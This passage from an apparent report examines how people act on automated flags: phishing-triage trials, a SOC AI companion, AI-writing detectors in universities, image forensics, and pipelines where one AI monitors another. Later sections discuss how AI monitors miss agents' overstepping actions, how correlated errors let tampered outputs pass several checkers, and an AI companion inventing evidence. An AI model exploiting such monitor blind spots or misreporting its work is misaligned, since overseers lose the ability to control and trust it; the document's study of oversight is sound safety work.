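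The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the collection, so Bono created some mistakes by reversing the agent's verdict and attaching a plausible explanation. Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. The agent's verdict was wrong on two of the 25, one malicious and one harmless. Analysts received four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and their pay depended on score and speed.

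Two headline results are that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and that their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono calculated both for a workflow that nobody followed in the trial. In this workflow, which Microsoft's product uses, the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. The calculation combines the third group's answers on the flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the others.

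The 6.5-fold gain also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails in the queue are malicious. An analyst without the agent then has to open eight or nine emails to find a malicious one, while an analyst with it opens only malicious ones. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The gain falls to 3.1-fold if 80% of the agent's flags are correct, it catches 80% of malicious emails, and 20% of emails in the queue are malicious.

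The 77% refers to the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of emails called malicious that really are) with recall (the share of malicious emails caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the agent never flags a harmless email, analysts who see only flagged emails cannot raise a false alarm, so their precision is 100% whatever they do, compared with 42% in the control group. With the less accurate agent, F1 rose by 48%, but recall was 70%, compared with 79% in the control group.

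Bono concludes that the agent's benefits come without any loss of protection, because the difference in recall was not statistically significant. But a small trial can easily fail to detect a real difference. Bono had suggested a margin of three percentage points for judging whether recall was maintained, and the estimated drop was four points even after adjusting for experience. The trial therefore does not show that recall was maintained with an imperfect agent.

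### What happened to the wrong verdicts

Comparing the same kinds of emails with and without verdicts shows the verdicts' effect most clearly. The table shows how often analysts called an email malicious.

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Control group | Group that saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 35% | 14% |
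| Not malicious | Malicious | 83% | 54% |

Bono's claim that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts is based on the first two rows. Seeing the verdict raised agreement with it by only six points, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and chance could explain both differences. Analysts who saw the verdict also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group did, so they seem to have investigated the flags.

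However, the analysts would have scored higher on those emails by accepting all five flags, which would have earned 16 points. At the rates in the table, they scored about 14.5, because they rejected 12% of the correct flags to catch just under half of the wrong ones.

Wrong "not malicious" verdicts had a much larger effect. Analysts who saw them missed 46% of the mislabelled emails, compared with 17% in the control group. These analysts were sceptical of the agent's "malicious" verdicts but much less sceptical of its "not malicious" ones. On the threshold measure from the first section, compliance with "malicious" verdicts was about 0.21 and reliance on "not malicious" verdicts was about 0.77.

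This may have been rational. They had read that 95% of the reassuring verdicts were right, and following them prevented many false alarms. Per queue, the group that saw the verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms on these emails and missed 0.29 more malicious ones. That was a net benefit as long as a miss was less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. In the trial's scoring, a miss was four times as bad, but it could be far worse in a real company, where one successful phishing email can give an attacker a way into the whole network.

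Bono concludes instead that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent judges "not malicious", since they mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. But when the agent wrongly gave a malicious email that verdict, analysts still caught it 54% of the time. They would catch none of these emails if the agent closed them itself. At the rates in the table, analysts using the agent would have caught about 81% of all malicious emails by reading the whole queue, compared with 70% by reading only the flagged ones. Reading the whole queue means reading an extra 20 of every 25 emails, so a SOC might reasonably choose to give up that protection to save time.

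The trial has other limits. The planted mistakes may have been harder to spot than real ones, because their explanations were chosen to avoid any obvious conflict with the email. Each analyst saw only 25 emails, too few to tire of the agent or learn where it fails.

### An AI companion in daily use

Banstola and colleagues studied a similar tool in real work, at the university SOC where two of them were analysts. They built an AI "companion" that looks up the evidence on an alarm and drafts the closing report. Six of the SOC's more experienced analysts used it on 108 cases in 2026, and three of them handled 100 of the cases.

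The analysts reused at least some of the companion's text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%. Their changes went almost entirely in one direction:

| Companion's verdict | Cases | Analyst's final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | Benign in all 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | Benign in 26, uncertain in 12, malicious in 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | Malicious in 22, uncertain in 1, benign in 7 |

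Some of these counts combine several of the paper's figures. As in Microsoft's trial, the analysts questioned alarms and accepted reassurance. They may have been entirely right to do so here, because most alarms at a SOC are harmless. In 15 of the 26 cases that analysts changed from uncertain to benign, the alarm was about a type of connection that the analysts knew students at the university often set up. The companion lacked this information.

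Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so we don't know whether any of the 38 benign ones were wrong. Bono had planted false reassurance, so he could measure how often analysts accepted it. Banstola and colleagues observed real work over several months, but could count only the mistakes that someone noticed.

The analysts used the companion for only three cases in the first four weeks, because they did not trust its written summaries of what it had looked up. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the original pages, which the text-only model could not have invented. Use rose quickly, and in the last four weeks the companion handled 48% of the SOC's cases. The researchers conclude that analysts will adopt such a tool if they can verify its evidence without redoing the work.

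A genuine screenshot can still accompany a wrong conclusion. In one case, an alarm included a link to known malware as background information. The companion looked up the malware and reported it as though it had been on the user's computer, although it had found no sign of it there. The analyst closed the case as benign. A screenshot of the malware's page would have been genuine, but it would not have shown that the malware was on the computer.

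In another case, the companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. But analysts sent the companion a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 cases, and an invented detail that nobody asked about would not have been counted.

The three main users estimated that the companion saved them time, and the researchers put the saving at 30% to 50%. The researchers had built the tool themselves and had no measured times for work without it. One analyst told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

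In 26 cases, the analyst deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. Often the analyst probably knew something that resolved the doubt. But a colleague who reopened the case would find a confident verdict, with no sign that the program that wrote much of the text had reported uncertainty.

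## Cases: schools, journals and newsrooms that acted on authenticity flags

Universities, journals and newsrooms run detectors on real work, and people there act on the results. These people are closer to the radiologist's position than most people in the experiments were, because they often can't tell whether a flag is right by reading the essay or looking at the news photograph. Most of these flags, though, mark a text or picture as AI-generated, not as an existing record that someone altered.

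### Flagged essays at Australian Catholic University

Many universities check essays for plagiarism with Turnitin's software. In 2023 Turnitin added an AI detector, which highlights suspect passages and estimates the percentage of the text that AI wrote. The company warns that the detector can be wrong and that universities should not punish a student based on its report alone.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes two students' cases at Australian Catholic University (ACU). A detector marked 84% of a paramedic student's essay as AI-written. The student sent in dozens of pages of evidence and asked what other evidence the university had. ACU sent back the same essay without the highlighting. A nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes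 was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job.

ACU staff asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. These provide a rough record of how an essay was written, but an honest student who kept no notes has nothing to show. ACU told Bergin that it no longer asks for this material.

The university also said that it immediately dismissed any case in which the detector's report was the only evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the report alone. Students often waited months for staff to examine their cases, so both accounts could be true if staff dismissed such cases as soon as they examined them.

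According to internal documents, there were nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. ACU called these figures "substantially overstated" and said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. ACU's figures are hard to reconcile with the documents. If only 10% of referrals were not about AI, and those made up half of the confirmed breaches, then ACU confirmed at most 20% of all referrals. With about 25% dismissed, more than half would have been neither confirmed nor dismissed.

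The share of dismissed referrals does not measure the share of wrong flags, because a university can dismiss a case for lack of evidence even when the student did use AI. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it.

### What a 1% false alarm rate means

Washington State University cancelled the same detector in February 2026. Davis (2026) told instructors in a memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, that Turnitin claims a false alarm rate of 1% to 2%, but that other studies found higher rates, especially for neurodivergent students and those with English as a second language. The university ran 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in the autumn of 2024, and Davis estimates about 1,485 false flags at the lower rate. That estimate is a little too high, because only human work can be falsely flagged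 and some of the work was presumably AI-written.

Suppose AI wrote 10% of this work and the detector catches 90% of such cases. It would then raise about 13,400 true flags and 1,300 false ones, so 91% of its flags would be right. For the detector in the theory section, only 1.8% of flags were right, mainly because altered scans were much rarer.

Punishing a student on a flag that is right 91% of the time makes sense only if punishing an innocent student is less than about ten times as bad as letting a cheater go unpunished. Many people would say it is worse than that. An instructor also doesn't know how common AI use is in a particular class. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, fewer than half of the flags would be right.

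The false alarm rate also depends on how a student writes. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares detectors on 135,389 academic texts before and after professional editing. Detectors that rely on statistics about individual words and word fragments had high false alarm rates and were often more likely to class the edited version as AI-written. Detectors based on likelihood ratios were more robust. A student who gets a lot of help with their English might therefore be more likely to be falsely flagged, depending on which detector the university bought.

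According to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), detectors do much worse on short answers, and most struggle with essays that a person and an AI wrote together.

Teachers who doubt a flag cannot reliably check it by rereading the essay. *Harnessing AI in Secondary Education to Enhance Writing Competence* (2024) summarises research in which neither new nor experienced teachers could reliably tell ChatGPT's texts from students' own. The experienced teachers did slightly better, but both groups were overconfident. In another experiment, researchers submitted wholly AI-written work in five psychology modules at UK universities, and 94% of it went undetected. These teachers and examiners judged the texts without a flag, so the results don't show how one would have affected their judgments.

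### From a score to a finding of guilt

A New York lawsuit shows how an AI detector's flag led to a finding against a student. Judge Marber recounts in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) that Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, handed in a history essay in November 2024 that he had written with a tutor's help. Turnitin's detector scored it as 100% AI-generated. His professor gave it a zero, met with him and reported him to the university's academic integrity officer. Newby denied using AI to write the essay, though the professor's report records him as saying he had used Grammarly, a program that corrects and rewrites text. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

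The integrity officer then sent Newby a notice that his professor had found him responsible. The professor was surprised and emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision. He encouraged Newby to contest the finding. Newby appealed to the same officer, who denied the appeal and said that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence good enough.

The professor thought he was passing on a suspicion, but the office treated it as a verdict. With responsibility divided this way, a detector's score can become a finding while each person involved believes someone else is making the decision.

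The parents' results should have been treated as evidence. Suppose Turnitin's detector catches 90% of AI essays and falsely flags 1% of human ones, so its flag multiplies the odds of AI writing by 90. If each of the parents' detectors is as good as the one in the theory section, a clean result divides the odds by 9.5. Together, the two clean results divide the odds by about 90, which cancels the flag. This assumes that the three detectors err independently, and that the parents did not keep trying detectors until they found two that cleared him.

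Marber annulled the finding in January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the charge, that the university had ignored the other detectors' results and denied Newby an adviser, and that an appeal to the official who made the original decision was not meaningful. She did not decide whether Newby had used AI. In court papers quoted by Newsday, Adelphi had defended the detector as "reliable, accurate and an important tool".

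### Rules against relying on a flag alone

Washington State University had a rule that a detector's verdict could not be the only evidence against a student, but some instructors broke it. Davis reports that between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing board ended in "not responsible" because there was no evidence besides the detector's verdict. Under the university's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, the instructor decides first and the board hears students' appeals, so that figure would not include students who accepted an instructor's decision.

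The instructor's standard of proof is "more likely than not", and a flag that is right 91% of the time would meet it on its own. The rule asks for more, with good reason. Nobody knows how often a flag is right in a given class, some honest students are much more likely than others to set off the detector, and a student cannot rebut a percentage. Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* describes a board that looks for patterns, inconsistencies and corroboration across several sources.

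The University of Melbourne has a similar rule but defended keeping the detector. In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, it argues that much of the criticism concerns poor free detectors or wrongly assumes that a high score leads automatically to an accusation. But students, tutors and student advocates interviewed by the student magazine Farrago suggested that staff often fail to distinguish a flag from evidence.

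Neither university let students see the detector's report. Davis counts this against the detector, because a student who saw a false flag in advance could warn the instructor. But a student who had cheated could also use the report to rewrite the essay until the flag disappeared.

Some of the nine South African universities covered in Mashabane's *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026) had also stopped using detectors. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania let its contract lapse because of new terms rather than accuracy, according to its *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026).

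Switching a detector off also causes problems. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a forum post about the Washington State decision, complains that instructors lost the tool mid-semester without warning, when unauthorised AI use was already substantial. They now have to rely on their own suspicions. Davis cites research in which people who often use AI recognised its writing better than novices did, but even they could wrongly accuse 4% or more of human writers, which is higher than the false-positive rate Turnitin claims.

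### Figures in scientific papers

Image-screening software can compare the figures in a paper with one another and with a database of published images. If it flags two pictures of cells as duplicates, the editor can put them side by side. If every speck matches after rotating one picture, the editor can see the duplication without special skill and no longer has to trust the software. The editor still has to find out whether the authors duplicated the image by mistake, perhaps by inserting the wrong file, which their original data may show.

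When an image is wholly synthetic, an editor has no matching image to compare it with. The flag rests on statistical traces, while the editor sees a plausible picture of tissue. The reader studies showed that even people trained in such images often cannot tell whether one is synthetic. Reviewers may know even less, since a paper can use several techniques and they may not be experts in the one that supposedly produced the image.

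Hartung and colleagues therefore want journals to demand the original data before publication, when authors are more likely to still have it. An original file with its metadata (the technical details recorded with the image) is much harder to fake than the image alone. They add that demanding the data also seems to deter fraud.

Estimates of how many papers have problem images vary widely. Hartung and colleagues cite two studies that found inappropriate reuse or duplication in 3.8% and 6.1% of papers. Automated screening found suspected manipulation in 5.7% and 8.6% of two smaller collections, but a scan of 760,000 articles put the rate of fraudulent image use at 0.6%. If the detector in the theory section screened whole papers, about 42% of its flags would be right if 3.8% of papers had problem images, and about 10% if 0.6% did. To learn how often real screening software is right, researchers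 would need journals to publish how many flags their editors confirm and dismiss.

Readers also catch altered images. In April 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a case report whose authors had used AI to move a ruler to the top of a picture. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) reports that a commenter on PubPeer, a website for discussing papers, pointed out the odd ruler soon after publication. The authors said they had not known the journal's rules and sent it their raw images. One of them remarked that AI could easily have fixed the ruler's disordered numbers, which were the commenter's biggest clue.

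### A fact-checker tests a watermark detector

Google's AI products add an invisible watermark, called SynthID, to the pictures and videos they make. Anyone can upload a file to Google's chatbot, Gemini, and ask whether it has the watermark. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that AI made or edited the file, but not finding it is much weaker evidence that AI wasn't involved, because the file could come from another company's AI.

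*Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes how the fact-checking site Lead Stories discovered that Gemini was giving wrong answers. While staff were checking a video, Gemini reported a watermark in one chat and none in later ones. Schenk then had Gemini draw a robot, photographed a fact-checker, and made a short video of each. He uploaded them in four separate chats, with the real item first in two and the AI item first in the other two.

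In all four chats, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when Schenk asked about the second. It therefore declared a real photograph AI-made when he uploaded it after an AI picture, and cleared an AI picture when he uploaded it after a real photograph. Each time, an on-screen message indicated that Gemini was contacting the detection tool. Schenk suspects that the detector was working and that the chatbot mixed up the results. Google told him in July 2026 that it had fixed the problem, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this.

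Lead Stories' staff noticed the fault only because they had asked about the same video more than once. Schenk did not need to be good at spotting fakes to run his test, because he knew where every file had come from.

Two other investigations found problems with the same tool. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a doctored picture of a woman crying that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported traces of Google's AI, then labelled the picture authentic, and finally reported that Google's AI had not made it. In October, Full Fact (2026) found five images shared by politicians that Google's detector had flagged as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool. These denials are weaker evidence of error than Schenk's own photograph, because a politician may not know how an assistant prepared an image.

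### An authentic video and a 96.9% score

In March 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed him. Social media users ran it through Hive, a commercial detector, which gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. Some presented this as proof that he was dead. According to the fact-checking site BOOM, earlier rumours and the chatbot Grok had already primed people to doubt the video.

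PolitiFact checked the video without relying on a detector. The café had posted its own pictures of Netanyahu's visit, and its interior matched older footage. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, think a filter or light edit had blurred the background and set off the detector. If so, the flag resembled the benign triggers of the previous section, because software had changed the picture of a real visit.

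Blachez and colleagues at the media-monitoring company NewsGuard also tested five detectors on 15 authentic news images related to the war in Iran and on two AI-edited versions of each. One version had only better lighting and a blurred background, while the other had a changed meaning, for example because a missile hitting a ship had been added. The table shows how many of the 15 images in each set the detectors flagged.

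| Detector | Authentic | Lightly edited | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(The article gives Hive's result as both nine images and 73%, which would be 11.) The two detectors that never flagged an authentic image missed the most serious forgeries. An editor who chose Sightengine to avoid false flags would have accepted ten of the 15 altered images if they treated unflagged images as authentic. Consulting several detectors would often not have helped, because they disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. With only 15 images of each kind, the exact rates are uncertain.

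### Which mistakes come to light

A false flag usually becomes public only if someone knows the truth and can get others to listen. Newby knew whether he had written his essay, but his family spent more than $100,000 on legal costs, according to EdScoop. Many students would have attended the plagiarism workshop he was given as punishment and said nothing. Some students who complain of false flags may have cheated, and a university that clears them for lack of evidence does not find out whether they did.

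Missed forgeries are even less likely to become known. A student whose AI-written essay passes has good reason to keep quiet, and so does a researcher whose synthetic figure gets through review. News reports therefore cover many false flags, but that doesn't show that false flags are more common than missed forgeries. The UK researchers could count the missed essays only because they had submitted them themselves.

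These cases are most useful for tracing how a mistake happens, such as when a professor and an integrity office each leave the decision to the other, but they cannot show how often mistakes happen. To work that out, even Washington State, which knows how many pieces of work it checked, would also need to know how many the detector flagged and which of those were written by AI.

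## Pipelines in which one AI checks another and a person decides

AI models now write code, answer questions and carry out tasks faster than people can check the results, so developers often have a second AI check the first and ask a person to decide only the cases it flags. That person may be in much the same position as the radiologist with the flagged chest scan.

Such a pipeline has up to four steps. An AI model, the producer, writes an answer, a program or a command. A checker, usually another AI model, examines this output and flags anything that looks wrong. If there are several checkers, an arbiter may settle their disagreements. A person then approves, rejects or corrects the flagged outputs, while the others usually go through unread.

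*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes using one advanced AI agent to monitor another as typical. (An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks, for example by running programs.) A flag from the monitor can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). Most of these flags indicate that an output is mistaken, unsafe or unauthorised, and few indicate tampering, so most of the evidence in this section is indirect.

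### Seven detectors and a judge

Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, built a pipeline that checks tamper flags. Seven detectors, each designed for certain kinds of forgery, examine the same image. Each returns a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a flag. Three also return a map of suspicious areas.

A detector can give a confident but wrong result on a kind of image it was not designed for. An AI model therefore audits each detector's result, using the image and a short description of what the detector is for. For example, it should discard a face-swap detector's flag on a picture with no face, or a score too close to 0.5 to be informative. Another AI model, the judge, weighs the remaining results, decides whether the image is authentic, and names the detector whose result was decisive. The pipeline ends with the judge's decision because the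 researchers did not test a human step.

They did test several versions on 200 images from outside the detectors' training data, half of them manipulated:

| Method of combining the results | Manipulated images flagged | Authentic images cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no AI | 100% | 7% |
| GPT-4o as auditors and judge | 99% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 as auditors and judge | 95% | 47% |
| Gemma 4 as auditors, GPT-5 as judge | 86% | 82% |

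The fixed rule classified an image as forged if at least one detector flagged it. This caught every forgery but also misclassified 93% of the authentic images, so a flag carried almost no information.

Li and colleagues conclude that the hard part is knowing when to trust a detector, since every version caught most of the forgeries. But the best judge, GPT-5, missed more forgeries than the others did, 14 in 100 compared with 5 in 100 for Gemma 4. Replacing Gemma 4 with GPT-5 moved the threshold measure c from −0.86 to −0.08, so much of the improvement on authentic images came from the pipeline being less ready to call any image manipulated. The pipeline also became better at telling authentic images from manipulated ones, with d′ rising from about 1.6 to 2.0.

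Even the best version would give a human reviewer many false flags. If it screened the 100,000 medical images from the theory section, of which 100 were altered, it would raise 86 true flags and about 18,000 false ones. About 1 flag in 210 would be right, compared with 1 in 56 for the single detector in that example.

The judge's reasons can mislead a reviewer too. With GPT-5 as judge, the pipeline flagged 86 of the 100 manipulated images, but it credited a detector suited to the actual forgery in only 72. In the other 14, it gave the wrong explanation for a correct flag. A reviewer might read about a face swap, see that the face was genuine, and dismiss the flag without noticing that someone had removed an object from the background.

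### An AI that approves another AI's commands

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve its commands one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that handles most of these approvals instead.

Reading files and editing them within the project need no approval. Most other actions go to the checker, which is also a Claude model. It sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it. The checker first makes a fast yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more slowly about anything it blocked. If it still blocks the command, the agent has to find another way to do the task. The user decides only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

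Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real actions and on 52 in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of overstepping actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. This kind of rise is hard to avoid, because a stage that receives only flagged items can remove flags but cannot add any, and the same is true of a person at the end of the pipeline.

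If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of this checker's blocks would be right. That is low, but a false block does little harm when the agent can try something else. The user does not have to rule on each block, so no one learns to ignore the checker because of false alarms.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, which gives them independent evidence that neither AI has, but they are not asked about the commands that the checker lets through.

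Some people keep a human check for work that affects others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets Claude Code run unattended on all his own coding, but when it reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out.

### What people approve when an agent asks

Before auto mode, the human step was a prompt asking the user to approve or refuse a command. Anthropic's first account reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

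A high approval rate does not prove that people approve without looking. If 97% of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. When Claude presents a plan for approval instead of a single command, users reject 39% of the plans. That suggests they read some of what they approve, though many of those rejections may have come from users who wanted a different plan, not users who saw a danger in the first one.

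An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The checker, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap:

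| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

If these testers had made the final decision on the 937 commands the checker blocked, and had decided as they did here, they would have let 800 run. A block is a warning, which might have changed their decisions, but no group in the experiment saw the checker's verdicts. The experiment therefore measured unaided review, not how people respond to a flag.

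The bottom row bears on whether people will catch what the checker misses. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They caught six of its 116 misses, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the checker's. Perhaps some commands looked less dangerous to both the testers and the checker.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This comes closer to measuring alert fatigue than anything in the studies of security analysts, although the prompts were routine requests rather than alarms. The drop may also have occurred because the people who got through 50 prompts were the ones who had been clicking quickly from the start.

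The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making a case for its own product. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Still, the testers failed to stop most of the dangerous commands, even though the text was in front of them and the danger was clear by design. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

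### People who rate AI answers with AI help

Developers also ask people to judge AI answers, both to train models and to test them. As the answers get harder to judge, developers have tried giving these raters an AI assistant that points out flaws. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that if the assistant gives raters an answer and a persuasive explanation, they might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of having a person judge.

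An early example was CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2024 to find bugs in AI-written code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran their own experiments on a task that people can check. They recruited members of the public online to judge whether single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI checker judged the same sentences by searching the web, selecting quotations as evidence, and reasoning to a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

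Over 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters for those sentences and the checker for the rest brought the overall accuracy to 89.3%. (The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.)

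The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, the results depended on what the raters saw:

- Search results and quotations alone helped when the checker was right, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. They did no harm when it was wrong, with accuracy at 64.0% compared with 61.5% for unaided raters.
- Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, so these raters were probably right only about half the time when the checker was wrong.
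- A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance.
- Two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor harmed. Raters may have ignored them because there was so much to read.

Most tamper flags are bare verdicts. When a bare verdict was wrong, it did not reduce accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the groups averaged only 72 people, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

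The benefit also faded with practice. When Jain and colleagues invited the same pool of raters back, the raters' unaided accuracy on all sentences had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full output with its confidence score now made them less accurate than having no help.

These raters were not experts and could look up any fact they doubted, so they were closer to the medical students with a drug reference than to the radiologist with the flagged scan. The experiment shows that a persuasive explanation can mislead people even when they can find independent evidence with a web search.

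*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a situation closer to experts ruling on AI flags. In the study, 45 scientists judged criticisms that AI models had made of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms concerned errors in the papers' code, and several scientists were impressed that the AI had read it at all. One wrote that a criticism seemed correct but that they had not gone through all the code and could not be certain. Another had used Claude Code to check whether a criticism was valid. These individual comments don't show how common either response was. But the second scientist's verdict would appear as human confirmation in any record of the process, even though it relied on another AI.

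*ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of april 2026* (2026) summarises a study in which people with AI assistance did slightly worse than the best AI auditor at telling whether someone had sabotaged a research project's code. As with CriticGPT, adding a person did not improve on the AI alone.

### When checkers miss the same things

A second checker catches more of what the first one misses when the two make different mistakes.

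Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of tampered items, and that the pipeline flags an item if either of them does. If their misses are independent, both miss an item 10% of 10% of the time, so only 1% get through. If their misses are identical, 10% get through and the second checker is useless. In between, let m be the share that each checker misses and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then

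P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

An AI checker is unlikely to be independent of the AI it checks. Developers train both on much of the same text, by similar methods, and may even use the same model for both. The checker may therefore accept the other model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

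The 33% is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are plausible to everyone. But Kim and colleagues also found that when one model marked the answers of less accurate models, it gave them higher marks than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Each was wrong on about a third of 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. A standard formula converts the correlation into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

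effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With k = 9 and r = 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

This test counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, and many of the sentences were ambiguous. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore have been readings that the models shared but most people did not. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, when the models instead chose the better of two answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the wording of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

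Using models from different families does help somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labels for products in online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Applied to the two checkers that each miss 10%, these correlations give:

| Correlation between misses | Tampered items that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
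| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.34 (different families, *SynthAVE*) | 4.1% |
| 0.39 (nine judges, Kohli) | 4.5% |
| 0.53 (same family, *SynthAVE*) | 5.8% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

A second AI checker would probably be worth having, but it would let through four to six times as many tampered items as it would if the checkers' errors were independent. This estimate is rough because nobody measured the correlations between checkers' errors on tampered items.

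Shared errors also make agreement between checkers look more convincing than it is. In the Target example, two independent flags raised the chance of an attack to about 24%. If the two products' misses had a correlation of 0.4, and so did their false alarms, the chance would be only about 4%, not much more than the 1.8% after a single flag. A reviewer who treated the flags as independent would overestimate the chance of an attack by a factor of about six.

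Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of AI reviewers on code, tutorials and scripts that came from one model and contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by that same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 56.7%. The different model may have been the better reviewer, because two reviews by it did not do significantly worse than one by each model. Song, who worked alone, also reports that none of the same-model records contain the model's original output.

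However, a model can catch some of its own mistakes when it reviews its work. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed vulnerable code they had written earlier and recognised 70 of 89 cases as vulnerable. Being asked to look for a flaw evidently helped them find it. But every program in the test was vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

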